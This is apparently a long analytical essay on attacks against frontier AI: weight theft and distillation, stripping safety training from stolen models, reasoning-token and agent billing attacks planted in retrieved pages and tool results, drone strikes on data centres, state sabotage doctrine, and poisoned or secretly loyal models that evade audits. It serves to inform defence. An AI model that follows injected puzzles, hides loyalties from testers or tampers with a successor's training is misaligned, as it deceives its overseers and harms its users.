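| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion |

For a thief who could not train a model himself, it would be worth spending $10 million to steal one that cost $41 million to train, the earlier estimate for a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters. Nevo and colleagues concluded that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would require much more investment over several years.

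Limiting outgoing traffic is one of the more promising defences because model weights take up so much space. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters fills 800 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 18 hours. If the owner limited the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit per second, copying would take 74 days, giving security staff much more time to notice. A thief could shorten this to about 19 days by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, or avoid the limit altogether by carrying out a disk.

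CNAS wrote in June 2026 that US companies had invested heavily in insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity to protect their models' weights. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these work, because companies keep the details secret. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, including limits on outgoing traffic, it said the measures were not designed to stop states that target the company specifically. The measures therefore don't cover the most expensive attacks on RAND's scale. Running a model in more data centres also means having more copies of its weights to protect.

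Publicly known leaks have involved smaller companies or people who already had permission to use the model. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, and the company's image models then appeared online. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model for download after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. No theft of a leading closed model from a major laboratory appears to have been publicly confirmed. However, such a theft could go unnoticed because the original file stays in place, and a victim that discovers one may prefer not to announce it.

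### Why nobody can recall a copy

An owner can ban a distiller's accounts but cannot delete a model the thief already has. Changing passwords or shutting down the original does not affect the stolen model either. A court might order the thief to destroy the file, but the court would have to find every copy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the AI capabilities that worry Western intelligence agencies as "already loose, downloadable and impossible to recall".

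The thief also escapes many of the owner's safeguards. A company like Anthropic runs separate programs that block dangerous requests, and it bans customers who misuse the service. These protections are on the company's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights avoids them. The copied model still tends to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove that tendency. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, using one graphics processor and less than $200.

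Distillation can also produce a model without safeguards, because the new model never receives the original's. Anthropic says that in its own research, models distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, but it gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since general reasoning helps with most tasks. However, distillers can add safeguards, and some will want to for commercial reasons.

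### What does the owner lose?

The owner has to pay to find out how the thief took the model and to block that method, but most of the damage can't be undone. The biggest loss is the time during which the owner would have sold something that nobody else had.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a stolen model loses value quickly. Suppose a hypothetical company earns an extra $50 million a month while its model is ahead, and free models catch up after four months. Its lead is worth $200 million on the day of release and $100 million two months later. A thief who published the weights at once could destroy most of the $200 million. A distiller who needed two months to collect answers and train a copy would threaten at most $100 million, and less if the copy were weaker.

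The four-month gap may already reflect theft, because many of the strongest open models come from companies accused of distillation. If copying helped them catch up, the gap would be wider without it, and the owners have lost more than a four-month lead suggests. How much wider is unknown, because nobody can isolate the effect of distillation.

Distillers can also repeat the process with every release, because each new model gives them better answers to collect. The owner may lose part of its lead each time. It receives some revenue when distillers pay for their queries. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the text that Alibaba may have collected would be worth $15 million to $38 million. Anthropic says that the proxy services often use stolen cards and access keys, in which case someone else pays.

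If an open model will have the same dangerous ability four months later, theft lets people misuse that ability four months sooner. That can still be serious, because software companies may need those months to repair flaws that the stolen model can find. The stolen model can also still be misused after a better one replaces it.

The greatest losses would probably come from the theft of models that the public cannot use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access makes a model much harder to distil, so an outsider who wants one has more reason to steal the weights. A state that wants the model's abilities for itself would also gain more from copying the model than from sabotaging it.

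## How much harm can denial of service do?

A denial-of-service attack usually leaves the victim's system intact. A blocked chatbot can be back online the same day, whereas an owner cannot recall a stolen model and may need months to find a backdoor. Most request floods are temporary and victims notice them at once, so people often consider denial of service the mildest of the three attacks. That description fits less well when an attacker quietly runs up a customer's bill, and it doesn't fit the Iranian drone strikes on data centres in March 2026.

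### Request floods

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic from many hijacked machines. The traffic can fill the network connection or overload the servers that handle logins and pass on requests. It doesn't have to reach the model, so the attacker needs no account. Defenders add capacity and discard suspicious traffic early, but malicious traffic is hard to identify when the hijacked machines behave like ordinary users.

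The best-known case is the attack on ChatGPT in November 2023. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) records intermittent outages over about 25 hours, from 12:03 Pacific time on 8 November until OpenAI declared the incident over at 13:21 the next day. On the evening of the 8th, the company reported "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* describes two earlier disruptions, of about two and a half hours on 7 November and just under two hours on the morning of the 8th. It is unclear whether the same attackers caused them.

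A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but OpenAI named nobody. The claim is weak evidence, since a group that wants publicity can gain from claiming any outage. An attack can also be hard to distinguish from heavy legitimate use. According to The Stack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested that the outages came from unexpected demand, and the company's engineers had once mistaken the rush of real users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack.

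DeepSeek had a similar problem in January 2025, just as its chatbot overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. It limited new registrations on 27 January and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could still log in, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025) reported that the service never went completely offline, but TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* says the disruption lasted several days.

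This case has better outside evidence of an attack. The security company NSFOCUS detected three waves of DDoS traffic against DeepSeek between 25 and 27 January. When DeepSeek moved to a different network address, the attackers followed, according to NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*. Another security company, XLab, saw at least two networks of hijacked machines join the attack on 30 January, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

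Nobody has established who was responsible. The same Chinese state-run newspaper stressed in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* that some of the attacking addresses were American, but the address of a hijacked machine doesn't show who controls it. DeepSeek's main loss was probably new users who tried to register during its most publicised week and did not come back.

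No comparable flood against a major AI service appears to have been publicly confirmed in 2026. In the year's largest disruption, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about half an hour of each other on 3 September. Nobody reported evidence of an attack, although the timing made it look like one at first. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and SpaceX traced Grok's failure to a computing centre in Memphis, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers identified no common cause.

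Ordinary faults can disrupt a service for about as long as an attack. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a tracker that relies on users' reports, counted 22 incidents with ChatGPT in the year to 3 September 2026. They lasted 22 hours and 29 minutes in total, close to the length of the 2023 attack.

### Inputs that keep a model busy

Someone with an account can disrupt the service with far fewer requests by asking for long answers, which take more computation than short ones. Long inputs also add computation, because each new token depends on all the text before it.

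Researchers first exploited this in 2020 with "sponge examples", inputs of ordinary length that make a network use as much time and energy as possible. Some contained unfamiliar strings that the tokenizer split into many small pieces. In tests on language models, they raised energy use by up to 26 times. A text of 50 characters slowed Microsoft's online translation service from one millisecond to as much as six seconds. The same text worked less well when the researchers sent it again, apparently because the service stored earlier results. The researchers proposed cutting off any request that used much more time or energy than normal. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack into training, so that the finished model was slow on every input.

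Reasoning models are much more exposed to denial of service because they often write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before they answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (*OverThink*, 2025) hid puzzles in web pages and documents that a model consults while answering. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then gave the user a normal answer. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question for three of the nine models they tested.

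| Model and type of question | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, short factual questions | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| OpenAI o1, questions about current facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| GPT-5, short factual questions | 150 | 2,940 | 20× |
| GPT-5, questions about current facts | 560 | 3,610 | 6× |
| Claude 3.7, short factual questions | 140 | 2,870 | 20× |
| Claude 3.7, questions about current facts | 340 | 1,710 | 5× |

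Under attack, o1 wrote about the same number of tokens in both cases. The increase was 46-fold in the first case and 13-fold in the second because the first question was easier and needed fewer tokens without the attack. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, the attack raised the reasoning cost of a short question from about 0.15 cents to 2.9 cents. An attacker would have to get an application to read the page about a million times to cost the application's owner $28,000.

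The effect varied more among coding agents. With poisoned project files or skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a task), Codex used about four times as many reasoning tokens, Claude Code 1.1 to 2.8 times as many, and OpenCode 10 to 13 times as many. The programs they wrote still passed every test, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Newer models were no more resistant. In a later revision of the paper, Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar, Roh and colleagues also say the price rose more than 16-fold between the two models, but they seem to have compared the new model's output price of $50 per million tokens with the old model's input price of $3. Using the old model's output price of $15, the cost of the reasoning in an attacked answer rose from about 2.6 cents to 19.5 cents, about 7.6-fold.

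Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts caught none of these attacks, because the puzzles contain nothing forbidden. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text cut a roughly sixfold increase to 1.5-fold or less, but the share of correct answers fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. All the accuracy figures in this test are multiples of ten, so it probably used very few questions.

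In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who is a customer and types the puzzle in directly. They trained a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles and tested them on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The answers averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. Two detectors working together flagged only 1.6% of the puzzles, although they caught every example from two older attacks that used less natural text.

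The detectors fail partly because the puzzles resemble legitimate work. Qwen3-32B, the open model used to test the detectors, wrote about 19,700 tokens for an attack puzzle and 12,700 for a problem from a mathematics competition. The puzzles were also much less effective when Kumar, Roh and colleagues tried them in their own setting, where they lengthened o1's reasoning by only 12%.

*Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports a larger increase, of up to 26.1 times on mathematics problems, from disrupting a problem's logic so that the model keeps searching for a solution. Checking problems for missing or contradictory information might catch many of these attacks.

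### How much capacity does a tenfold increase take?

Suppose a group of servers can generate 100,000 tokens a second and an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens. The group can then serve 100 requests a second. If every answer became ten times as long, it could serve only ten requests a second, and the owner would need ten times as many servers to keep up. If computing costs $10 per million tokens, each answer would cost ten cents instead of one.

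An attacker normally controls only some of the requests. If f is the attacker's share of requests and k is how many times longer their answers are, then

attacker's share of computation = (f × k) ÷ (1 − f + f × k)

If the attacker sends 10% of requests and makes each use ten times as many tokens, those requests take 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, of the computation. The average answer now takes 1,900 tokens, so the servers can handle about 53 requests a second, of which 47 are honest. A million requests cost $19,000 instead of $10,000. If the servers had enough spare capacity, though, honest users would notice nothing, and the only effect would be a higher bill for the owner.

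Liu and colleagues measured something similar on one server with eight chips. They made 10% of the requests malicious and varied the maximum answer length.

| Longest answer allowed | Share of computing time taken by the attacker | Fall in honest requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

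In the last row, the attacker took 64.3% of the time, so honest users should have lost about 64% of their service rather than half. The honest requests that remained must have been quicker than the original 100, which can easily happen in such a small sample. The main result is still clear: a lower limit protects the server but also cuts off honest users who need long answers.

The experiment is weaker evidence about large providers, because its server handled one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many at once on thousands of machines. If a service received a billion requests a day and limited each account to 100, an attacker would need 100,000 accounts to supply just 1% of the traffic. That is about four times as many as Anthropic linked to the three distillers it accused in February. A small company running its own model on a few servers is much more exposed.

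### Billing attacks

Some attackers leave the service running and make the customer pay for wasted work, which security researchers call "denial of wallet". The attack works on any service that charges by use. Agents are particularly vulnerable because they call a model many times for one task and resend earlier results with each call.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied a malicious outside tool that an agent already has permission to use. The tool returns a plausible but padded result and suggests another check. If the initial prompt has P tokens, each result adds T tokens and the agent makes N calls, the model has to read

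N × P + (N × (N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

tokens in total. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 2,000, twenty calls add up to 400,000 tokens. Forty calls add up to 1.6 million, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the bill.

In 243 test runs, the total input reached 14,293 times the size of the first call. That figure exaggerates the damage because the first call can be tiny. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 for a normal one. A person using an agent a few times a day might not notice, but a company running 10,000 such sessions a day would lose about $34,000 daily until it noticed the charges.

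The increases in other tests varied widely. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times through long chains of tool calls, while the agent still finished its task. In one example from *OverServe* (2026), the tool reported its status accurately, but the agent kept checking it and made 42 calls, an 8.4-fold increase. Of those calls, 38 were status checks.

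A spending limit is the obvious defence, but an agent that reaches it stops before finishing its work, so the attack still causes an outage. With a fixed limit of $0.10, agents in tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues completed only 13 of 24 tasks, compared with 22 when the limit depended on whether the agent was making progress. Shortening old results also helped. On 12 tasks that required earlier information, agents succeeded 10 or 11 times when the software shortened old results, but only twice when it deleted them. These defences contained every recurring attack in a set of replayed sessions, though a live attacker could adapt to them. Few developers seem to have similar defences, since only 71 of 3,830 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools contained any visible safeguard of this kind.

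### What does an hour offline cost?

For the company that runs the model, an upper limit on lost revenue is easy to calculate. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year, which is about $5.4 million an hour. If Claude had been completely unavailable for 25 hours, the length of the attack on ChatGPT, Anthropic would have lost at most about $134 million in revenue for that period, or 0.3% of the year's total.

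The revenue actually lost in those hours would be smaller, because subscribers pay by the month and rarely get money back for an outage, and customers who pay per token may send the same work later. Most outages also affect only some models or some users. But the limit leaves out refunds, repairs and customers who leave for good. If an outage drove away customers who brought in 1% of revenue, Anthropic would lose $470 million a year, more than three times the revenue from those 25 hours. Repeated outages are therefore more dangerous to a company than you would expect from their total length.

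Customers can lose more from an outage than they pay for the service. Suppose a software firm spends $500 an hour on a model that its 100 programmers use, and each programmer costs $80 an hour. If an outage halves their output, the firm loses $4,000 an hour, eight times what it pays for the model. A second supplier would usually reduce the loss, but both suppliers can fail at once. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, had problems on 3 September because Claude and Grok failed together.

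### Drone strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. There is little doubt who was responsible, unlike in the ChatGPT and DeepSeek cases. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

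AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once. Several large banks, payment companies and the delivery service Careem reported disruption. The effects still looked modest at first. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasted the local disruption with earlier AWS software failures that had caused outages worldwide.

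The damage looked much worse by September, when the sites in both countries were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported that some customers had permanently lost data. They had presumably kept all their copies in the damaged region. A customer with a copy elsewhere could have been running again within hours or days.

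The strikes hit general cloud facilities, and there is no public evidence that they destroyed a major AI model. But AI companies also depend on a small number of very large sites, which are hard to hide. AWS's guards, fences and cameras protect against intruders but not against missiles. In the expected-loss formula, such an attack has a long duration, a high recovery cost and possibly a permanent loss. The earlier hypothetical example of a half-day outage left out all three.

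### Interrupted training runs

An attack that stops a training run does limited damage if the developer saves copies of the model often. Take the hypothetical run described earlier, which costs $41 million and takes 36 days on 16,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the chips cost $48,000 an hour. If the developer saves a copy every hour, a power cut wastes half an hour of work on average, worth $24,000. The idle chips cost more, at about $1.15 million for each day the run is stopped.

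The loss rises sharply if the attacker also reaches the saved copies. If an intruder deleted them all near the end of the run, the developer could lose almost the whole $41 million. If a strike destroyed the chips, replacing them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $480 million, and the developer might have to wait months for delivery. Keeping copies of the model at another site prevents the loss from deletion, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the weights.

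Sabotage of a training run may not be visible either. The former ByteDance intern's colleagues reportedly saw experiments fail without knowing why. A developer could blame repeated crashes on faulty hardware for weeks, while still paying for the chips.

### Hospitals, armed forces and security teams

The harm from an outage depends mostly on what people were using the service for. In February 2024, according to US prosecutors, Anonymous Sudan attacked the computer systems of Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, whose emergency department had to send patients elsewhere for about eight hours. Those systems were not AI, but a hospital that relied on a model to sort urgent cases could face the same problem, and restoring the model would not undo the harm to patients treated too late.

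Even a few seconds' delay can be too long for machines that have to react quickly. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks that place text where a robot's camera will see it, so that the model controlling the robot takes longer to decide. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in three seconds. A safe design would stop the vehicle or switch to a simpler control system whenever the model took too long. An armed force can't always do the same, because a drone or missile defence may fail at its task if it pauses.

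Security teams face a different risk, because an attacker can use an outage to hide a break-in. If a company relies on a model to examine suspicious logins, an intruder could overload the model, break in and steal files while the alerts pile up, and then let it recover. The company would see a short outage and might not look for a theft. Its best protection is to block risky logins when the model is unavailable, though this also locks out some employees.

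## What do states and other attackers gain from each attack?

An attack that would ruin a victim may still not be worth an attacker's trouble. How often each attack happens depends partly on what the attacker expects to get from it, which this formula breaks down:

attacker's payoff = s × G − c − a × P

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the gain if it does, c is the cost of trying, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and P is the penalty that follows. A rational attacker picks the attack with the highest payoff, or none if every payoff is negative.

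Suppose a state that lags in AI is considering three operations against a leading foreign company. The dollar figures are invented, and they represent what the state's leaders would be willing to pay for each operation's gains, since those gains are only partly financial.

| Operation | s | G | c | a | P | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | 0.4 | $500m | $10m | 0.3 | $100m | $160m |
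| Planting a backdoor through web text | 0.02 | $2,000m | $1m | 0.05 | $500m | $14m |
| Flooding the service for a day | 0.9 | $20m | $1m | 0.2 | $30m | $11m |

If it succeeded, the backdoor would gain the attacker four times as much as theft, but its chance of success would have to rise from 2% to about 9% for its expected payoff to match theft's. The penalty for being identified can also be negative, because a group that wants publicity, as Anonymous Sudan apparently did, benefits from being identified.

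### Five kinds of attacker

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that states are the most likely to try to tamper with an advanced model, because they have strategic reasons, large budgets and a record of similar operations, such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The main deterrents are diplomatic consequences and retaliation if the victim works out who did it.

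They leave criminals off their list of main threats because stealing weights or demanding ransoms pays better. A criminal could profit, they suggest, by buying a share and then biasing investment firms' models towards it, but could not predict how far the models would move the market, and regulators look for unusual trades. They think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try poisoning but would probably be limited to crude attacks on public datasets.

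The table extends the comparison to all three attacks and to commercial rivals and activists. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Attacker | Model theft | Data poisoning | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | High: it gets an ability it could not quickly build | Uncertain: the gain could be very large, but success is unlikely and hard to confirm | Low in peacetime, high in a crisis, when a few hours can matter |
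| Commercial rival | High: it can sell a similar product sooner | Low: the victim's customers may go to a third company, and discovery would bring lawsuits | Low: a short outage wins few customers |
| Criminal | Medium: he can sell the file, demand a ransom or use the model without safeguards | Low: other crimes pay more for less work | Medium: floods are cheap, and he can demand money to stop |
| Activist | Low: most want to stop or shame a company, not run its model | Medium: even a failed attempt draws attention and makes scraping more expensive | Medium: the effect is public and immediate |
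| Insider | High: he may already have access, and rivals or foreign states would pay | Medium: he can get past the filters, but few people could have done it, so suspicion soon falls on him | Low: it satisfies a grudge but earns nothing |

Banerjee and Aarne write that US espionage law clearly applies to an insider who corrupts a model while working for a foreign government. The penalty for other insiders is less certain. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has applied it to an employee who used legitimate access to corrupt a model.

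### What a state gets from theft

A state that steals a model can use it immediately and check that it works by running it. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep the country competitive even if its own industry fell behind. The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese companies already value American models' abilities, though they don't show that the government wants the weights.

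Whoever steals a model still needs chips to run it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives this as the main reason to doubt that theft would be enough for China. If one country can run a million copies of a model and the other only 100,000, the second gets a tenth as much work from the same model.

### Influence, covert control and doubt

Poisoning could give a state influence over what a rival's public reads. The Pravda network may be attempting this, though the evidence mostly suggests that its content reaches chatbot answers through retrieval rather than training. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying result of poisoning, because it needs no trigger and testers can find it by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly. They add that people disagree about what a neutral answer is, so a government's tests for bias could themselves become political.

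Attackers would gain much more from covert control. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 who poison a coding agent so that it writes subtly insecure programs, but only for American organisations. The developer finds out after nine months. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the unsafe, and companies and government agencies have to rewrite years of software. They also imagine an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a certain marking, then fails to fire.

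The coding story starts with a break-in at the developer, which lets the operatives study its filters before they write any poisoned text. The same break-in might also have let them copy the model's weights, which would have benefited them sooner and more reliably than poisoning.

Attackers gain more from covert control as a government relies more on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

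A state might also gain by making its rival doubt a model. Delaney suggests that China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely say that it had, and so discourage the US from using the model for military work. A false claim takes almost no effort, and the rival could not easily disprove it, because nobody can yet show that a large model has no backdoor. But the rival could dismiss the claim as a bluff. To prove it, the attacker would have to reveal the trigger, which would help the rival repair the model.

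### Disruption at a chosen moment

Denial of service gives a state little of lasting value in peacetime, since the victim usually recovers within days. Its advantage is that the attacker chooses when it starts and can see immediately whether it worked. If an outage in the first hours of an invasion were worth $500 million to the attacker instead of $20 million, the payoff in the example would rise from $11 million to $443 million, well above the payoff from theft.

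A state at war also has less reason to hide. Iran's Revolutionary Guard publicly explained why it had targeted the Amazon site in Bahrain. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies already have strong commercial reasons to keep their services running, but this argument applies only to ordinary outages, not to drone strikes.

### How a growing lead changes the choice

A lagging state has little reason to sabotage its rival while the rival's lead is small. Delaney points out that if the lagging state can keep stealing model weights, a large gap may never open, and the state does not have to risk a war.

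Theft becomes less attractive as the lead grows. The leader may tighten its security or keep its best models for internal use, and stolen weights go out of date sooner if the leader is improving quickly. If the chance of stealing the weights in the example fell from 40% to 5%, the payoff would drop from $160 million to a loss of $15 million, and poisoning would have the higher payoff.

But poisoning is slow, because a state that begins only when it feels threatened may have to wait for its rival's next model, and by then the rival's lead could be decisive. If that lead is growing fast, the state has more reason to use cyberattacks or physical strikes, unless it planted a backdoor years earlier as a precaution. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of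 disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

Better protection for weights could make sabotage more likely. Delaney notes that people who want states to be able to deter each other might advise against the highest level of security, because weaker security would let rivals see more of a project and disrupt it without missiles. A serious drawback is that the same weaknesses would help thieves.

### The argument that states would sabotage a bid for dominance

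*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that states will turn to sabotage. The argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would vastly exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task.

They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that it might overcome even its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never use this power against them, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, by covertly degrading its training runs, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by destroying its data centres. If every state expects this, none will try to build superintelligence first.

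Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under the nuclear doctrine states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project in advance. They think the clearest provocation would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They claim that states are already close to this situation, and they say governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses and by placing data centres far from cities.

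Data poisoning is one possible form of this sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists model poisoning alongside cyberattacks, and describes destroying data centres or chip supplies as more extreme steps.

### Would a rival notice in time?

A state can stop a dangerous project only if it knows the project exists. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because a better algorithm can bring sudden progress. He cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A state that misses such a breakthrough could lose its chance to act, while one that mistakes an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance could start a conflict needlessly. Closer spying may not reduce tensions, because the target cannot tell whether the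 spies want to monitor its progress or steal its work.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can advance in AI through small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack the way a missile launch would.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat can deter rivals without an exact threshold. The US has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

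The reply deals better with unclear thresholds than with false alarms. A vague threat may make a rival cautious, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to reduce that risk. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, argues that this part of the original proposal is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

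### Would sabotage start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk a serious attack on American AI projects, because the US suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state that fears retaliation may not attack, and if its rival expects this, its threat to attack has no effect. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns of the opposite danger. He and two RAND colleagues had argued that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

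Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They say clear warnings and limited early steps would give a rival the chance to back down. Their argument is reasonable if states would attack anyway. But a doctrine that treats bombing data centres as normal could make such attacks more likely if most governments would otherwise never consider them.

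Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Iran's strikes in March 2026 weaken that point, but they took place during a war, so they are not evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

### Would it work?

MIRI's main objection is that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet seems to have damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, spying, hacking and bombing never halted AI development.

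Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the hardware is exposed. Leading projects need chips worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground, and other states could cut off the supply of new chips for months or years. They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a rival completely, because the threat alone forces the rival to spend money on protection.

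Most of this reply concerns hardware and supply chains, and it does little to support poisoning. The developer can discard a model version that poison has made visibly worse. A hidden backdoor that leaves performance unchanged, as in the command-line agents, does not slow the rival down either. Poisoning might still keep the rival from trusting its model in a war, but that is a different goal from delaying superintelligence.

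Delaney estimated how likely the whole argument is to hold. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The three figures are his own judgements, so the result reflects one informed person's doubts about the argument.

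Mazarr proposes that the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their systems and societies hard to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became too well protected for covert sabotage, states that still wanted to stop them would have only physical attacks left.

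### Secret loyalties

Some recent research concerns secret loyalties, which are planted tendencies for a model to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state while appearing to work normally. Unlike a model with a basic backdoor, one with a full secret loyalty would need no trigger and would choose its methods to suit the situation.

Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat to a model's integrity, because a model that schemes can hide its aims from testers. They also say that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme, though future models may have both. A state could use such a model to spy on thousands of offices at once.

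Banerjee and Aarne doubt that anyone could give a model a sophisticated secret loyalty by poisoning web data, since it may require more precise control over training than an outsider has. Insiders are better placed, and the most senior ones may be the most dangerous. A chief executive can often override security rules and give a business reason for unusual access, and might use a secretly loyal model to influence politics for personal benefit. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that an AI system used in research could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own aims.

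In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a secret loyalty limited to narrow circumstances. They found that black-box audits mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data detected it. This is a problem for government customers, who can usually query a model but not inspect its training data.

Checking the data may not always catch poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe a newer method, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples a language model failed to filter out even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They call for government teams to test developers' security and for private firms to try to poison advanced models, which would show more clearly how often these checks fail.

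### Waiting months for an uncertain result

Poisoning a rival's model through the web has serious drawbacks as a weapon. The attacker has to wait for a crawler to collect the text, for the developer to train on it and for the target to adopt the model. A political leader who wants an effect before an election or a battle therefore cannot rely on the attack to work in time. The developer may also replace the model within months, and the new model might not have the backdoor.

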